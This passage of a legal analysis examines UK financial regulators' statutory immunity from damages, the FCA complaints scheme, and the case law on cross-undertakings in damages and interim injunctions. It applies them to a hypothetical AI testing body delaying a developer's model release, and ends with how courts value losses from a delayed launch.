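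The other exception allows damages for an act that was unlawful under section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act 1998, which forbids public authorities to act incompatibly with rights under the European Convention. The FCA can in principle owe these damages even if its officials acted honestly, though the conditions for an award are demanding. If the events in *Jain* had happened a few years later, this exception would have mattered to the owners far more than the one for bad faith, since the tribunal had found no bad faith.

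### Challenges that the immunity leaves open

The immunity covers only damages, so a firm can still ask a judge to cancel an unlawful FCA decision through judicial review, and can recover its legal costs if it wins. A judge may ask someone seeking an injunction to promise to pay any losses the injunction causes. The Supreme Court dealt with that promise separately in *Sinaloa Gold* (2013).

Most firms would challenge an FCA restriction in the Upper Tribunal rather than by judicial review. When the FCA imposes a restriction with immediate effect, it must give the firm written reasons, consider its reply and tell it that it can go to the Tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh. The Tribunal can suspend the restriction until it decides the case, but only if this would not harm the people the restriction protects or the working of the market. A developer would find it very hard to show that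 suspension would be harmless if testers believed its model could attack computer networks.

The Tribunal does not award lost profits to a firm that wins. In a case about a restriction, it normally sends the decision back to the FCA to reconsider in light of its findings. Each side usually pays its own legal costs, but the Tribunal can make the FCA pay if the FCA's original decision was unreasonable. Northmoor would be better off than the Jains, whose tribunal could not award costs, but a 30-day hold would almost certainly end before the hearing.

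### The complaints scheme

A firm that wants money can also use the scheme that Parliament requires the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England to run for complaints about themselves. The FCA's *Complaints against the Regulators* (2023), the policy statement behind the current rules, describes the scheme as a counterbalance to the immunity. The rules, which the regulators published under the same title (2023), took effect on 1 November 2023.

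Anyone directly affected by a regulator's conduct can complain within 12 months of learning of the problem. FCA staff who were not involved investigate from the documents, without interviewing anyone, and aim to finish within eight weeks. A complainant who disagrees with the result can go to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, who is appointed by the Treasury and independent of the regulators.

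The Commissioner can recommend a payment but cannot order one. The Treasury confirmed this in a parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, and added that the FCA alone is responsible for how it spends its money. If the FCA rejects a recommendation, it only has to publish its reasons.

Such payments used to be called "ex gratia", meaning made without legal liability. The FCA now calls them "discretionary compensatory payments". It will consider paying for a financial loss only if it failed clearly and significantly and was the sole or primary cause of the loss. Even then, it warns that the payment is unlikely to cover the whole loss. For distress and inconvenience, the rules set bands that range from up to £100 to over £2,500 in exceptional cases.

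The regulators originally proposed limiting payments for financial loss to £10,000, except in exceptional circumstances. They received 411 responses, and the Bank of England's *PS10/23* (2023) acknowledges that a large proportion of respondents did not support the limits. The regulators dropped the £10,000 figure but kept the rule on causation. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish revised complaints scheme*, that rule was controversial because the FCA had first announced it without consulting the public, and a Complaints Commissioner had criticised the FCA for relying on it.

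The sums are tiny by a frontier developer's standards. Between January 2017 and December 2022, the FCA made 1,598 payments. The most common amount was £75, the average was £182, and only five reached £10,000. The payments totalled about £290,000, less than half of what the government paid the Jains. The PRA made two payments of £75 each. The regulators promised to review the bands for distress and inconvenience every two years, starting in November 2025.

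The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) explains why investors rarely get compensation for financial losses. In most complaints, a firm took the investor's money and the FCA failed to stop it, so the FCA can say that the firm was the main cause. In one case that year, the Commissioner, Rachel Kent, found serious failings in the FCA's supervision and recommended that it contribute to the loss. The FCA accepted her findings but refused to contribute, and offered £500 for distress and inconvenience. In her report on the case, Kent noted that the FCA could still pay in "exceptional" circumstances when someone else had contributed to the loss, but had not said which circumstances would qualify.

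In 2025/26 the Commissioner investigated 210 allegations and upheld 24. She proposed 34 remedies and reported that the FCA did not accept three of them. *The Financial Conduct Authority's response to the Complaints Commissioner's Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) puts the number at two. On either count the FCA nearly always does as she recommends, but most of her recommendations cost little. Its refusals included the payment for financial loss and her request that it revisit its handling of complaints about the British Steel pension scheme, in which many steelworkers had received bad advice.

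Under a scheme of this kind, Northmoor would be able to show that the testing body was the sole or primary cause of the delay, because nobody else stopped the release. Investors usually fail this test. Northmoor would have more difficulty showing a clear and significant failure. The FCA gives repeated errors, with many chances to correct them, as an example of a significant failure, and says that a failure is unlikely to be clear if there is a reasonable explanation. One undetected fault in a testing rig might not qualify. In the unlawful version, denying Northmoor a hearing would be a clear failure, particularly if the body had broken its own written procedure.

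But Northmoor might not get that far. The FCA will not investigate a complaint that it reasonably thinks belongs in the Upper Tribunal or another court, and it can postpone an investigation while its own action against the firm continues. It also excludes complaints about its rule-making, so if a testing body delayed a whole class of models by making a rule, no developer could use such a scheme.

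One of the few complaints that the FCA had been too strict was about guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which covers the difference between what a car is worth when it is written off and what the owner paid or still owes. The FCA thought the policies were poor value, and in early 2024 firms making up most of the market agreed to stop selling them until they improved. The Commissioner considered whether it was right to allow a period when customers could not buy the insurance. She found that the FCA had balanced the competing considerations, and did not uphold the complaint. A developer that paused a launch at a testing body's request and later complained could expect a similar outcome.

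### The argument over repeal

The regulators defend the immunity mainly on the ground that it lets them act robustly without being distracted by damages claims. The 2023 policy statement also quotes the Treasury minister who took the original legislation through the Commons in 2000 and did not want people to "take pot shots at the FSA". There is also a fairness argument. Financial firms fund the FCA through a levy, so without immunity, well-run firms, and eventually their customers, would pay for its mistakes. If AI developers funded a testing body in the same way, Northmoor's compensation would come partly from its competitors, some of which had gained customers while Heron was off the market.

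The argument against immunity is that a private inspector who carelessly caused the same damage might have to pay for it, and that having to give an apology and £75 does not make a regulator careful. The best-known example is the collapse of London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold high-risk bonds to ordinary savers. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge who investigated the FCA's supervision of LCF, concluded in December 2020 that the FCA had not done its job effectively. Parliament then passed an Act that allowed the Treasury to pay many of the bondholders 80 per cent of their losses, up to £68,000 each. Taxpayers therefore paid for the failure, and the bondholders could not have sued the FCA for it.

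In November 2022 MPs on the committee for what became the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 debated a proposal to change this (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 16*, 2022). The new clause would have allowed a claim against a regulator if a consumer had suffered a material financial loss, the loss resulted from a prohibited activity within the regulator's remit, and the regulator had negligently failed to do enough to prevent it when it knew or should have known what was going on. Martin Docherty, the SNP MP who moved the clause, said that 11,000 LCF bondholders had reportedly lost more than £200 million. They might not all have qualified, because issuing bonds of that sort was not in itself prohibited.

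Three Conservative members of the committee liked the principle but thought the drafting needed work. Stephen Hammond, for instance, asked how to define a "material" loss or decide whether the regulator could have acted differently. The minister, Andrew Griffith, said there "may be something here" and promised to take advice, and Docherty withdrew the clause. The resulting Act left the immunity unchanged but amended the complaints scheme, having the Treasury appoint the Commissioner and requiring the regulators to summarise each year why they had not followed her recommendations.

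New Clause 16 would not have helped Northmoor, which is not a consumer, and nobody carried out a prohibited activity. Its complaint is also that the regulator did too much, whereas most criticism of the FCA is that it did too little. That includes most of the large cases now before the Commissioner, which concern failed lenders, mini-bonds and pensions. Thousands of people who have lost their savings can get their MPs' attention much more easily than an American company whose model was released a month late. Parliament could weaken the FCA's immunity to help savers without helping firms under a wrongful restriction. Simply repealing the immunity might not help savers much either, because after *Poole* a claim that the FCA did not prevent someone else's wrong would usually fail.

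Another Financial Services and Markets Bill entered the Lords in May 2026, and peers proposed 68 pages of amendments for its committee stage. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), these included a proposal for a new Office for Financial Regulatory Accountability and amendments meant to prompt debate on the regulators' functions and duties. Such an office could embarrass a regulator but would not compensate anyone. The committee's debates ended on 8 July, and the immunity is not among the topics that Regulation Tomorrow (2026) picked out from them. The bill was due to reach its report stage on 7 September, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). In its July response to the Commissioner, the FCA was still citing the immunity as a reason for limiting what it pays.

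### What the immunity adds to the ordinary law

Negligence claims against regulators nearly always fail even without an immunity, so the most practical benefit of paragraph 25 to the FCA is that it can end a case early. Judges are reluctant to throw out a claim before trial if the law is unsettled, as Lonrho's case against the trade secretary showed. A regulator without an immunity may therefore spend years disclosing emails and preparing witnesses before it wins. With paragraph 25, the FCA's lawyers can ask a judge to strike out an ordinary negligence claim at the start, without arguing over what the FCA knew or how its staff behaved.

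The immunity does not stop a claim if the claimant alleges bad faith and has enough evidence for the allegation to go to trial. The Bank of England had an immunity when BCCI's depositors sued it, but it still spent almost two years in court. An immunity may even make such cases nastier, because a claimant who would have been content to prove that an official was careless has to try to prove dishonesty instead.

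Paragraph 25 also protects individuals. Without such protection, a claimant could name a junior official as a defendant, perhaps to put pressure on the employer. Most employers would pay the official's legal bills, but being sued would still be unpleasant for most people. A testing body will have to recruit engineers who could earn much more at the companies they test, and promising that these companies cannot sue them for an honest mistake may help. Parliament could protect staff in this way while leaving the body itself liable, as it did in the food safety law that the Weltons relied on.

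The immunity matters most in the few kinds of case that a claimant might otherwise win. If the officer who made the Weltons rebuild their guest house had worked for a body with this protection, the Weltons would probably have got nothing. He presented his invented requirements as part of his job, and "purported discharge" seems wide enough to cover them. A developer's claim would probably fail for the same reason if it had spent months changing a model to meet demands that the testing body had no power to make. A claim like Lonrho's, over a restriction left in place too long, would also fail, however strong it was.

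For Northmoor, the immunity would mostly turn a probable defeat in negligence into a certain one.

### Other regulators

The financial regulators are better protected than most. The PRA's immunity is worded almost identically to the FCA's, and the Bank of England has one when it acts as a monetary authority. Parliament and ministers have reused the wording for narrower functions. Better Regulation's *Regulation 11 Exemption from liability in damages* reproduces a 1999 version, with the same two exceptions, for the authorities that approve settlement systems, which banks use to complete payments and share trades. Outside finance, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, has a similar clause.

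Other regulators with powers close to a hold appear to manage without a general immunity.

| Regulator | Power closest to a hold | Protection from damages claims |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Stop a financial firm's business, immediately if necessary | General immunity, except for bad faith and human rights damages |
| PRA | The same for banks and insurers | The same |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Order a business to stop a practice while it investigates | Protection from defamation claims over its decisions, but no general immunity |
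| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Ask a court to restrict access to an online service | No general immunity |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Suspend a medicine's licence | No general immunity |

There is no obvious principle behind these differences. A drug company can lose far more from the suspension of a successful medicine than most financial firms could lose from an FCA order. History probably explains part of this, since Parliament first gave the Bank of England and the new investment regulator immunities in the 1980s and repeated them in later Acts. Financial regulators also face unusually many potential claimants, because one firm's failure can harm thousands of savers.

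Regulators without statutory immunity rely on the ordinary law, which usually protects them. In *Smith v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), a girl who had developed a serious illness after taking aspirin sued over the timing of an official warning about giving it to children. She lost because the timing was a matter for the judgment of experts and officials. The case still had to go to trial, which the FCA could probably have avoided because of its immunity.

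A new AI regulator could follow either model. The Business Committee's proposed regulator would act by its own order, as the FCA does, rather than apply to a court as Ofcom must. Ministers who wanted the new body to act quickly would have a reason to copy paragraph 25. They would then have to decide whether to copy the complaints scheme too, since the FCA presents it as the counterpart to its immunity.

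### AISI's position today

AISI has no immunity clause, because no Act created it. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a developer would sue the department. Hammond told the committee in 2022 that the FCA had "Crown immunity" and that the government did not. That wording is confusing, because the FCA's protection comes from an Act, not from the Crown. The Crown, which here means central government, lost most of its own protection under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 and is now liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer is.

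AISI therefore relies on the ordinary law of negligence and on any disclaimer in its testing agreements. A disclaimer must be reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which applies to government departments as well as businesses. A judge would probably accept one between a department and a large company with good lawyers, particularly if the company paid nothing for the tests. It would not protect anyone who had been dishonest, and it would not bind customers such as Pellow, which had signed nothing.

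AISI cannot order a developer to delay a release, so its biggest legal risk at present may be a leak. To test a model properly, its staff may need access that no customer has, such as a version without the usual safeguards. If they carelessly leaked such a version, the developer could claim for breach of the agreement or of confidence, and AISI would have no equivalent of the FCA's immunity under paragraph 25.

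AISI's position would become more awkward if Parliament adopted the Business Committee's plan and gave the new regulator an immunity, because AISI's testers could then face a negligence claim over a faulty test while the regulator that had relied on it was immune. A developer that could not sue the regulator over a hold might also sue the department instead, because the evidence had come from AISI. The testers would not obviously be "acting as" the regulator's staff while they worked in their own laboratory for their own employer. The developer would still have to get past *Harris v Evans*, the bungee-jumping case, but it could at least bring the claim. Parliament could prevent such claims by naming AISI in the clause, much as it named the FCA's investigations for other regulators.

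## Cross-undertakings in damages when a regulator goes to court

Parliament could make the testing body ask a High Court judge for an injunction, as Ofcom must, instead of letting it hold a model by its own order. Anyone who wants a court order before trial normally has to promise to pay for the harm the order does if it turns out to be unjustified. If the testing body gave that promise, Northmoor might recover its lost sales even in the mistaken version, without having to prove carelessness or bad faith. But judges usually excuse public bodies from giving it.

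### How the promise works

An interim injunction is an order to do or not do something until a court can try the case. The judge who grants it has seen only part of the evidence, usually on paper, so some interim injunctions are bound to be mistakes. Since the first half of the 19th century, English judges have therefore required the applicant to give a cross-undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to pay for losses if the injunction proves wrong. Lord Justice Lewison has called this promise "the price for interfering with the defendant's freedom".

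The current rules are in Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil cases in England and Wales. The *Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* replaced the whole of Part 25 from 6 April 2025. The leading cases quote an older practice direction that no longer applies, but LexisNexis' *Interim and final injunctions* advises that the rewrite was not meant to change the substance of the law.

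The applicant files evidence, which must set out all the relevant facts, and normally gives the other side at least three days' notice of the hearing. An applicant with a good reason, such as a launch planned for the next morning, can apply without notice. The judge then fixes a second hearing where the other side can reply.

Under rule 25.9, the order must contain an undertaking by the applicant to pay any damages the respondent suffers that the court thinks the applicant should pay, unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge must also consider whether to require the undertaking to cover anyone else who may lose money because of the order, such as Pellow. A judge cannot force an applicant to give an undertaking, but an applicant who refuses will not normally get the injunction.

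The undertaking rarely matters after trial unless the applicant loses. The respondent can then ask for an inquiry, a hearing to assess its losses from the injunction. The court will ordinarily order one even if the applicant did nothing wrong, and it measures the loss much as it would for a breach of contract. It can still refuse to enforce the undertaking if the respondent has behaved so badly that payment would be unfair.

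*Company insolvency*, a case note from the barristers' chambers XXIV, gives an example. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) suspected the company Abbey Forwarding of evading excise duty and demanded more than £5 million. It persuaded a judge to appoint a provisional liquidator, who takes control of a company before the court has decided whether to wind it up. Judges normally require the same undertaking for this as for an injunction, and HMRC gave one. The appointment closed the business. A court later found that there had been no evasion, and HMRC withdrew its demands two days before an appeal hearing. Abbey then asked for an inquiry into its losses. Without the undertaking, it would have had to sue in tort, as the Jains did.

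Part 25 has a special rule for some environmental claims but none for regulators. Judges developed the regulators' exemption in cases about drug prices, Sunday trading and a share fraud.

### Hoffmann-La Roche and the price of Valium

In 1973 the government ordered Roche to cut the price of two tranquillisers, Librium and Valium. Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, gives the new prices as 40 per cent of the 1970 price for Librium and 25 per cent for Valium. Both Houses of Parliament approved the order, which followed a report by the Monopolies Commission. Roche claimed that the order was invalid because the Commission had treated it unfairly. Hansard (1973) records a minister telling MPs that the company wanted the government to agree conditions for a possible repayment of the difference between the old and new prices. In effect, Roche was asking for an undertaking before anyone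 had gone to court.

In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, reported in 1975, the government asked the courts for an injunction to make Roche obey the order but declined to give an undertaking in damages. The Crown had traditionally given no undertakings because nobody could sue it for damages in the ordinary way. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 had removed that reason, and the House of Lords accepted that a government department protecting its own property or contracts should give an undertaking like anyone else. But it held by four to one that the government did not have to give one in this case.

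The four judges in the majority had different reasons. Lord Reid thought the Crown should have to give an undertaking in such a case only for a special reason. Lord Morris focused on Roche's threat to charge prices that were, on the face of it, illegal. Lord Cross drew a distinction that could matter to an AI developer. He thought it might be fair to require an undertaking if a company argues that the order does not cover what it is doing, but that only exceptional circumstances would justify one if the company argues that the order is invalid.

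Lord Diplock called the case a "law enforcement action". The Crown was carrying out its duty to the public to see that people obeyed the order, not protecting an interest of its own, and an injunction was the only means of enforcement the Act provided. He thought judges should look at the circumstances of each case and not require an undertaking as a matter of course. A company that attacked the order's validity would have to make a strong case before a judge put any condition on the injunction, and even then the judge might hesitate, because taxpayers would have to pay.

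Lord Wilberforce dissented, mainly because the government stood to gain from an order that might prove invalid. The National Health Service bought about 90 per cent of the drugs, so if Roche eventually won, the government would have used an invalid order to buy tranquillisers cheaply for as long as the injunction lasted, and would keep the savings. He also had little enthusiasm for the general English rule that people must bear the losses that invalid government action causes them.

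A testing body would make no such profit from holding Heron, so even Lord Wilberforce's main argument would not help Northmoor, but Lord Cross's might. If the Act covered only models above a certain level of capability, Northmoor could argue that Heron fell below it. That defence would be about what the law covers, and Northmoor could say that the testing body should give a cross-undertaking in damages to support its reading of the Act. If Northmoor argued instead that ministers had set the level unlawfully, its position would be much like Roche's.

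### Kirklees and Sunday trading

It was not clear whether the exemption covered public bodies outside central government. The House of Lords addressed this in *Kirklees v Wickes* (June 1992), reprinted in Nuneaton and Bedworth Borough Council's *Authority Bundle*. The Shops Act 1950 banned most Sunday trading and required local councils to enforce the ban. The fines were so low that large stores could pay them out of the extra sales, so councils began to ask for injunctions. The stores replied that the ban was contrary to European law, a question that could take 18 months to settle if an English court referred it to the European Court of Justice.

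In May 1990 a High Court judge ordered Wickes, a DIY chain, to stop Sunday trading in Kirklees until trial, without requiring the council to give an undertaking in damages. Councils obtained about 100 similar injunctions. The Court of Appeal then held that the council had to give an undertaking. Two of its judges thought that only the Crown was exempt. Lord Justice Beldam thought that where only one side stood to lose money, excusing the other from the undertaking would put the whole risk of injustice on the side that could lose.

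Kirklees refused to give the undertaking, so the Court of Appeal discharged the injunction. About 100 other injunctions ended for the same reason. Lord Goff remarked that no council seemed to feel able to risk its limited funds by giving an undertaking, and that large stores were trading on Sundays "up and down the country".

The House of Lords allowed the council's appeal. Lord Goff read *Hoffmann-La Roche* as replacing a Crown privilege with a discretion for the court that depended on what the public body was doing. He thought it would be extraordinary if a council with a statutory duty to enforce the law had to give an undertaking when the Crown did not. The council's power to prosecute made no difference, because prosecution had not worked. A testing body that Parliament set up as an independent regulator outside any government department would therefore benefit from the exemption as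 much as a minister would.

### Sinaloa Gold and the bank

Northmoor's customers and its cloud host would want to know whether the exemption also applies to them. The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013) concerned third parties like them. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the FCA, alleged that Sinaloa Gold was selling shares without authorisation or an approved prospectus. It obtained an injunction freezing the company's assets without notifying the company first. Sinaloa had six accounts at Barclays, which nobody accused of wrongdoing.

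In one paragraph of the injunction paperwork the FSA declined to give an undertaking, but in another it promised to pay third parties' reasonable costs and any losses that the court thought it should cover. The FSA had included the promise about losses by mistake and asked the court to delete it. Barclays objected. A High Court judge sided with the bank, the Court of Appeal sided with the FSA, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the bank's appeal.

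The FSA had always accepted that it should pay outsiders' costs, such as the staff time a bank spends finding out whether it holds a suspect's money. Outsiders' losses can be much larger. In an earlier case between private companies, a judge had required an undertaking to cover income that a port might lose because a ship carrying frozen cargo was occupying its quay. Barclays argued that it made no sense to cover costs but not losses. Lord Mance, who gave the court's judgment, thought there was a practical difference, because a regulator can afford to promise reasonable expenses, but an open-ended promise to cover everyone's losses might stop it from going to court.

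Lord Mance's main reason for not requiring an undertaking applied to respondents as well as outsiders. A private claimant sues in its own interests and can fairly be asked to risk its own assets. A public authority enforces the law for everyone else, often because it has a duty to, and has only the money it receives for that purpose. He accepted the criticism that earlier cases should not have put weight on how strong the government's case looked. A regulator with a strong case will hardly ever have to pay under an undertaking, so the strength of its case is a poor reason not to require one.

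Both sides agreed that the FSA's statutory immunity did not prevent a judge from requiring an undertaking. The promise is made to the court, and a payment under it is not damages in the legal sense. So if Parliament copied paragraph 25 for a testing body that had to apply for injunctions, the judge would still decide whether to require an undertaking, unless the drafters dealt with the question expressly.

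The Supreme Court concluded that a regulator in the FSA's position should not have to give an undertaking unless the circumstances of the case justify one. Anyone who fears a loss should explain it to the court and ask the judge to continue the injunction only if the regulator gives an undertaking. A judge who does not require one should remember that innocent people may lose money they cannot recover.

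### When a judge might still require an undertaking

Academic writers have criticised *Sinaloa Gold*, and judges have since shown some reluctance to take it further. In *The Commissioners For HMRC v Payroll & Pension Services (PPS Umbrella Company)* (2024), a Court of Appeal case, HMRC had asked for provisional liquidators to be appointed to a payroll company, claiming that the company owed it about £7.4 million in national insurance contributions and had apparently committed fraud. The High Court judge agreed, but only if HMRC gave an unlimited undertaking. HMRC gave it and appealed.

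HMRC lost. Lord Justice Newey thought it was acting as a creditor trying to get its money, using remedies open to any other creditor, and that it could have sued for the debt in the ordinary way. The money would benefit the public, but that did not make the case law enforcement. Lord Justice Lewison added that appointing a provisional liquidator almost always ends a business at once, while an interim injunction is meant to keep things steady until trial. He also pointed out that public bodies have no general protection in litigation, and that the Supreme Court had refused in 2022 to give them general protection on legal costs.

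The Court of Appeal refused HMRC's request for a financial limit on the undertaking, partly because HMRC had produced no evidence about its budget and could not say what the limit should be. By then another judge had dismissed HMRC's petition to wind up the company because there was a genuine dispute about whether it owed the money. He nevertheless thought that there had been "a fraud of some sort".

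A testing body asking for an injunction under its own Act to protect the public would be much closer to the FSA than to HMRC in this case. Northmoor's best precedent is probably *Customs and Excise v Anchor Foods* (1999), in which Customs wanted to stop a company from selling its business while it claimed unpaid duty. Mr Justice Neuberger said he would not ordinarily require an undertaking from Customs. He required one in that case because Customs' claim was speculative, the company had been open about the sale and had obtained independent valuations, and the injunction could cause the company large losses that nobody would otherwise compensate.

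Northmoor could similarly argue that it had given the testers everything they asked for, that the result came from a new and little-tried method, and that it would have no claim in negligence if the result was wrong. It could also cite Lord Justice Lewison's remark about liquidators, since a month may be a large part of the time in which a new model leads its rivals. But Customs was trying to protect tax revenue, and a judge may be much less willing to risk discouraging a body that is trying to prevent attacks on computer networks.

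As a compromise, the judge could accept an undertaking capped at a fixed amount. A testing body that wanted a cap should avoid HMRC's mistake by proposing a figure and bringing evidence of its budget. The judge could start from Northmoor's sales forecasts for March when setting the amount.

AISI could be in a weaker position than a regulator. Suppose a developer promised in its testing agreement not to launch until AISI had finished its tests, and then prepared to launch anyway. The government could ask for an injunction. But it would be enforcing a contract, and under *Hoffmann-La Roche* the Crown should then give an undertaking like any other claimant. The government would argue that it was protecting the public, though after the HMRC case that might not be enough. A voluntary system could therefore expose public money to a compensation claim that would not arise under a compulsory one.

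### Holds by notice and holds by injunction

The FSA could freeze the assets of an authorised firm, which it supervised, without going to court. It could ban the firm from disposing of its assets and notify its bank, and a bank that then let the money go would have to pay the FSA the same amount. With no court involved, the FSA had no judge to give an undertaking to, and the immunity ruled out a claim for damages. The FSA needed an injunction against Sinaloa because Sinaloa was not authorised. Lord Mance thought there would be an "apparent imbalance" if the regulator risked having to pay only when it needed a court order.

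His argument is fair, but it would equally support the opposite conclusion. If people who lose money through an injunction deserve protection, arguably so do people who lose it through a notice. Lord Scott took a similar view in *Jain*, where he suggested letting magistrates require undertakings from authorities that asked them to close a home without first telling its owner. A notice can't carry an undertaking in the same way, because no court is involved, so Parliament would have to write a right to payment into the Act.

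The Business Committee's proposed regulator would act by notice. The table compares what would happen to the losses from delaying Heron if the model turned out to be safe.

| How the testing body stops the release | Is there an undertaking? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| By its own notice | No. There is no court to give one to. | Northmoor, Pellow and the cloud host each bear their own. |
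| By injunction, on the usual terms for a regulator | No, or only for outsiders' costs. | The same, except that the host may recover what it spent on complying. |
| By injunction, with an undertaking for Northmoor's benefit | Yes | The testing body pays Northmoor. Pellow and the host still bear their own losses unless the judge extends the undertaking to them. |

If the cloud host's engineers spent two days removing Heron from its British machines, their time would be a cost of complying, while the income missed as those machines sat idle would be a loss. Pellow would receive nothing under a promise limited to costs, because it would have nothing to comply with.

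Northmoor would still benefit in other ways if the body went to court. It would get the hearing it never got in the unlawful version, within days if the body had first applied without notice. The body would have to put all the relevant facts in evidence, including any that favoured Heron. When the OFT restricted the London Metal Exchange on a rival's uncorroborated word, no judge had asked what other information it had.

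An outsider who receives the order but did not attend the hearing can ask for a copy of the material the judge saw. The cloud host might therefore get the test results, which Northmoor would not want a supplier to see and which might show how to misuse Heron. The testing body would have to ask the judge to keep them confidential.

Parliament could also combine the two methods, so that the testing body issued a notice and went to court only if the developer ignored it. That would bring the case very close to *Hoffmann-La Roche*, because the judge would be enforcing an order that was valid on its face. Even if the judge required an undertaking, Northmoor might recover little under it. Northmoor already had to obey the notice, so the testing body would argue that the injunction itself had caused no loss.

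### Asking a court to suspend a hold

Now suppose the testing body has imposed the hold by notice, and on 2 March Northmoor applies for judicial review and asks a judge to suspend the hold until the full hearing. This is also an application for interim relief, and the judge will start from the test in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), a patent dispute.

isurv's *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* sets out the steps. Northmoor must show that there is a serious question to be tried, which means that its claim is not frivolous. The judge then asks whether damages would be enough to compensate Northmoor if it had to wait and won at trial. If so, it should normally get no injunction. If not, the judge asks whether Northmoor's own undertaking would be enough to compensate the other side if the hold turned out to be justified. If that does not settle the matter, the judge weighs the harm on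 each side, which lawyers call the balance of convenience.

The question about Northmoor's own damages favours Northmoor, because it would probably have no right to any. An immunity like the FCA's strengthens this point, since the testing body could hardly argue that Northmoor can be compensated later. The question about Northmoor's undertaking is much harder for it. The testing body would lose almost no money if Heron went on sale. The harm would fall on people whose networks criminals attacked, and paying them afterwards, if anyone could identify them, would be a poor substitute for preventing the attacks.

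So the judge would probably have to weigh the harm on each side, and the public interest would count heavily for the testing body. In *Factortame (No 2)* (1991), a challenge by fishing companies to an Act of Parliament, Lord Goff said that "matters of considerable weight" must justify stopping an authority from enforcing what appears to be the law. A strong case that the law is invalid helps the challenger but is not always required. A judge might give somewhat less weight to a hold on one model, because it is a single decision by a regulator and not an Act of Parliament.

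The House of Lords' *Regina v. Secretary of State For Health and Others* (2000) shows that a company can be refused an injunction even if its legal challenge later proves correct. Tobacco companies persuaded a High Court judge to stop ministers from implementing a European ban on tobacco advertising. The Court of Appeal set the injunction aside, applying a European test under which financial loss did not count as irreparable. The European Court of Justice then annulled the ban before the House of Lords gave judgment. A British court would now apply its own test to a British hold, and would take more account of losses that Northmoor could never recover. But it would probably be at least as cautious about security as the Court of Appeal was about smoking.

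Northmoor would have a better chance if it asked for less. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, a judge can attach any terms that seem just. Northmoor could ask to supply Heron over the internet to only the dozen firms with contracts, while its staff monitored how they used it. If the test results proved correct, it could cut the firms off within minutes. A judge would almost certainly refuse to let a developer publish an open-weight model in the meantime, because nobody could take it back. In the unlawful version, the judge might also leave the hold in place and order the testing body to disclose its results and hear Northmoor within a week.

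If the judge did grant an injunction, Northmoor would have to give the undertaking, because it would be acting in its own interests and could not use the exemption for law enforcement. It would promise the court to pay whatever the testing body lost, perhaps the cost of a few weeks of extra monitoring. The judge would also have to consider whether the undertaking should cover anyone else who lost money because of the suspension, such as a hospital that criminals attacked with Heron's help. A judge can also suspend an official decision with an order called a stay. Rule 25.9 does not strictly apply to stays, but the judge could probably insist on an undertaking for one too.

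If Northmoor promised to cover outsiders' losses, one serious attack on a hospital could cost it more than it would earn from a month of UK sales, so its directors might decide that the suspension was not worth the risk. They could ask for a limit on the promise, as HMRC did. They could also point out that the hospital would have to prove that the attackers used Heron and would have failed with another model, which would often be difficult.

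In the mistaken version, the undertaking would cost Northmoor nothing, because the testers would find their own mistake on 29 March and Heron would have been on sale for most of the month. The unlawful version is harder if Heron was dangerous and somebody used it for an attack in March. The June judgment would mean that Northmoor had been entitled to sell Heron all along, so the court would be unlikely to enforce the undertaking, and the hospital would bear its own loss.

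## Calculating the loss from a delayed launch

If Northmoor wins a right to payment, because a judge required an undertaking or an official acted in bad faith, someone must work out what it would have earned from Heron in the UK in March, when nobody there could buy the model. Judges have done this most often in medicines cases where the owner of a drug patent obtained an interim injunction against a cheaper copy and then lost at trial.

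### Eleven months of perindopril

In *Les Laboratoires Servier & Anor v Apotex Inc & Ors* (2008), Mr Justice Norris had to value the loss from an eleven-month delay. The French company Servier sold the blood pressure drug perindopril as Coversyl. Its basic patent protection had run out, but it had a later patent on one form of the drug. Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic medicines, thought the later patent plainly invalid and began selling its own version on 28 July 2006. It sold 529,751 units for about £4.1 million in six days before Servier obtained an injunction. In July 2007 another judge found the patent invalid.

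At the inquiry, Servier put the loss at £400,000 and Apotex put it at £27 million. Servier argued that everything that followed the end of the injunction, including new competitors and falling prices, would have happened eleven months earlier without it. Apotex argued that the two companies would have had the market largely to themselves, at high prices, until the patent trial.

Norris was certain that Apotex would have made some profit. He ignored the possibility that an East European company would also have launched, because it had threatened to several times but never did. He gave a 67 per cent chance to a scenario in which Apotex was Servier's only competitor and Servier offered discreet discounts, since it still expected to win the patent case and did not want to drive down its own prices. Apotex would then have made £22.5 million. He gave the remaining 33 per cent to a scenario in which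 Servier treated its monopoly as lost and supplied cheap versions through two partners, which would have left Apotex with £7.9 million. Weighting the two profits by their chances gives about £17.7 million, which he rounded down to £17.5 million because he thought only "broad justice" was possible.

The figure of £22.5 million came from an accountant's model, which produced £23.4 million by assuming a price of £6.50 and half of a market of 800,000 units a month. Norris checked it against Servier's actual sales during the injunction, which were about £74 million. He cut those to about £45 million to allow for lower prices, then halved them. The check was rough because it compared Apotex's revenue with an estimate of its profit.

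The judge was also unwilling to find minor faults in Apotex's evidence. Servier had obtained its injunction in 2006 partly by saying that Apotex's losses would be easier to calculate than its own, so it could hardly complain in 2008 that the calculation was too complex. Servier had also declined to produce full details of its own sales, and its figure of £400,000 looked odd beside the roughly £10 million it had paid another company to stay out of the same market. A testing body would face the first of these difficulties if it told a judge in March that money could compensate Northmoor, then argued later that Northmoor's losses were guesswork.

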